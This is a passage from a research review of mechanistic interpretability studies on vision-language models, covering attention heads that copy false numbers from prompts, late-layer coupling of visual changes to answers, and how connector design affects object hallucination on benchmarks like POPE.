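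The paper's figure of at least 40% is in percentage points; in relative terms, copying of the number fell by 84% to 97%. The random control and the colour test make this good causal evidence in all three models. POPE accuracy changed by at most one point, so these heads seem to play little part in the errors that Liu, Zhong and colleagues studied.

LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL started from the same pretrained language model, so their head numbers are comparable. Heads 3 and 6 in the first layer ranked highest in both models, and five of the top ten heads were the same. The models share four important first-layer heads, whereas random selection would produce an overlap of only one or two. This suggests that the copying heads come from the language model. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that heads prone to hallucination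 may inherit their strong attention to text from the language model.

Inherited heads can still behave differently across models. Head 3 of the first layer attends almost entirely to nearby text in LLaVA-OneVision, but the head with the same number in Qwen2-VL also attends to image tokens. The top head in Janus-Pro attends mostly to the image.

Removing the heads also changed each model's answers differently. The prompts gave the number as a digit, so the experimenters could separate copying the prompt's form ("3") from copying its content ("three"). They measured the probability of the true number when the prompt was accurate. In Janus-Pro, the digit became less likely and the word more likely. In Qwen2-VL, the reverse happened. In LLaVA-OneVision, both kinds of copying declined, and attention to the image rose most, by 12 points in the third layer.

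These differences are harder to interpret than the shared effect. They describe how the models word their answers, which already varied before the intervention; LLaVA-OneVision, for instance, mostly wrote numbers as words. The experimenters also removed only three heads from Qwen2-VL, because removing ten disrupted its answers, so some of the apparent difference in mechanism may come from the unequal interventions.

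### When a visual change reaches the answer

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses 197 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary picture and an edited one that has a different correct count. One pair might show an ostrich with two legs and an ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones.

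The correct count was often still present in the model. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to read the count from the last position of the prompt. When the model gave the familiar count for an edited picture, the probe for at least one middle layer assigned the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% for the 7B version.

They then asked at which layers a change in the probe's reading predicts a change in the output. For pair $p$ and layer $\ell$, they fitted

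$$M_p=a_{g(p),\ell}+\beta_\ell\,\hat u_{p,\ell}+\varepsilon_{p,\ell}$$

where $M_p$ is how far the edit moves the model's output towards the new count, $\hat u_{p,\ell}$ is how far it moves the probe's reading in standard deviations, $a$ is a constant for the topic of the pair, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers, the slope $\beta$ was 0.12 for the middle third of the backbone and 0.88 for the last third.

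The same late coupling appeared in two more models. It began at a normalised depth of 0.71 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 0.59 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.77 in LLaVA-v1.6-7B. As with the visual integration point, the starting depth is the informative part, and it differs by almost a fifth of the backbone. The weak coupling in early layers may also partly reflect weak probes, whose accuracy in the 3B model rose sharply only after layer 16.

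Zhou and colleagues ran the causal test only in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They took the last position's state from a run on the edited picture and copied it into a run on the ordinary one, one layer at a time. The copied state had little effect on the answer's score before the late layers. At layer 27, a normalised depth of 0.77, the effect jumped from 0.07 to 0.22, and it reached 0.30 at the output. Nearly all of that jump came from the layer's attention block.

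The image may have influenced earlier layers even where the measured effect was small. The experimenters replaced only the state at the last position, so later layers could still get information about the ordinary picture from the image tokens and the question. The visual information may have been at those other positions until attention moved it to the last one. Replacing states across the whole sequence can have much larger effects. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) did this and changed 60% to 84% of answers from the visible content to the familiar content.

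The paper also tests how much models depend on visual detail by blurring images in seven steps. On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of these were correct, although overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. The high score is not very surprising, because these answers are as accurate as they were on the clear images, and a model that answered "no" to every blurred image would keep all its original "no" answers.

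### Shared function, different implementation

In the three studies, interventions have similar effects across models, but where or how they work differs. Suppressing selected blocks makes five models answer "no" more often, but the blocks' depth profiles differ between models. Removing a few heads stops three models from copying a false number, but the heads attend to different things in different models. Visual changes become linked to the answer late in three models, but the link starts at different depths, and the causal evidence comes from only one model.

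In a fourth study, *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) ran causal tests on all five of their models and found a clearer difference in implementation. They showed the models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour this strawberry was or what colour strawberries usually are. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the attention heads stood out in their patching tests. Removing the heads that promoted the switch between the two answers made the models report the visible colour in 68% to 96% of the cases where they had correctly given the usual one. It changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the visible colour.

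In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads shifted 19 to 24 points of their attention from the image to the text when the question was about the usual colour. In PaliGemma, they attended to the image about equally for either type of question, and only the content they read from it changed. A detector based on attention would find the switch in the first two families but miss it in PaliGemma.

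The asymmetry partly depends on how the researchers found the heads. They compared two questions about the same picture, which favours heads that respond to the question. When they compared two pictures with the same question, removing the heads they found changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about the visible colour, which is still less than the effect on answers about the usual colour.

The task can also change the result within a model. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reports that image attention and hallucination are linked in opposite directions on POPE and on a set of COCO images.

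### What a grid of controlled variants would add

None of these studies can show why the implementations differ, because their models differ in several parts at once. In *Where Hallucinations Live*, Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to an explanation by training two connectors for LLaVA-1.6 on the same 50,000 captions, with the encoder and backbone frozen. One connector replaced each image vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, as models with discrete image codes do. The other was an ordinary two-layer network.

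The model with discrete codes answered "yes" to 85.5% of POPE questions, and switching off attention in the first layer lowered this to 14.1%. With the ordinary connector, the same change lowered it from 13.7% to 8.7%. Both models had the same backbone, so the difference in effect came from the connector alone. The paper attributes this to the discrete codes, but the connector that used them also had only one linear layer. Testing a connector with one linear layer and no codes would separate the two explanations.

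The result also depended on the length of the list. The first layer's attention promoted "yes" at two of the four lengths tested, suppressed it at one, and had no measurable effect at the other. Repeated training runs would show how much of this variation is chance. Released models differed even more. Switching off the same attention raised POPE accuracy by 4 points in VILA-U, hardly changed it in LLaVA-1.6, and lowered it by 34 points in Qwen2.5-VL.

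One experiment could train every combination of two backbones and two fusion designs, joined tokens and cross-attention, three times on the same data. Comparing the three runs of each combination would show how similar the important components can be when only the random seed changes. If components match as closely across fusion designs as across seeds, the backbone probably determines them. If they match only within a fusion design, the way the image enters the model matters. The suppression test should then report hallucinations and omissions separately, with random blocks suppressed as a control in every model.

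The copying heads are easier to test across models, because the nine LatentLens models already combine three encoders with three frozen backbones. A researcher could ask these models to describe one more object than an image shows, then remove the heads that cause the copying to confirm their role. The same backbones could then be given a sentence saying there are three waterlilies, followed by a request to describe the four. If the same heads cause the copying without an image, the mechanism belongs to the language model.
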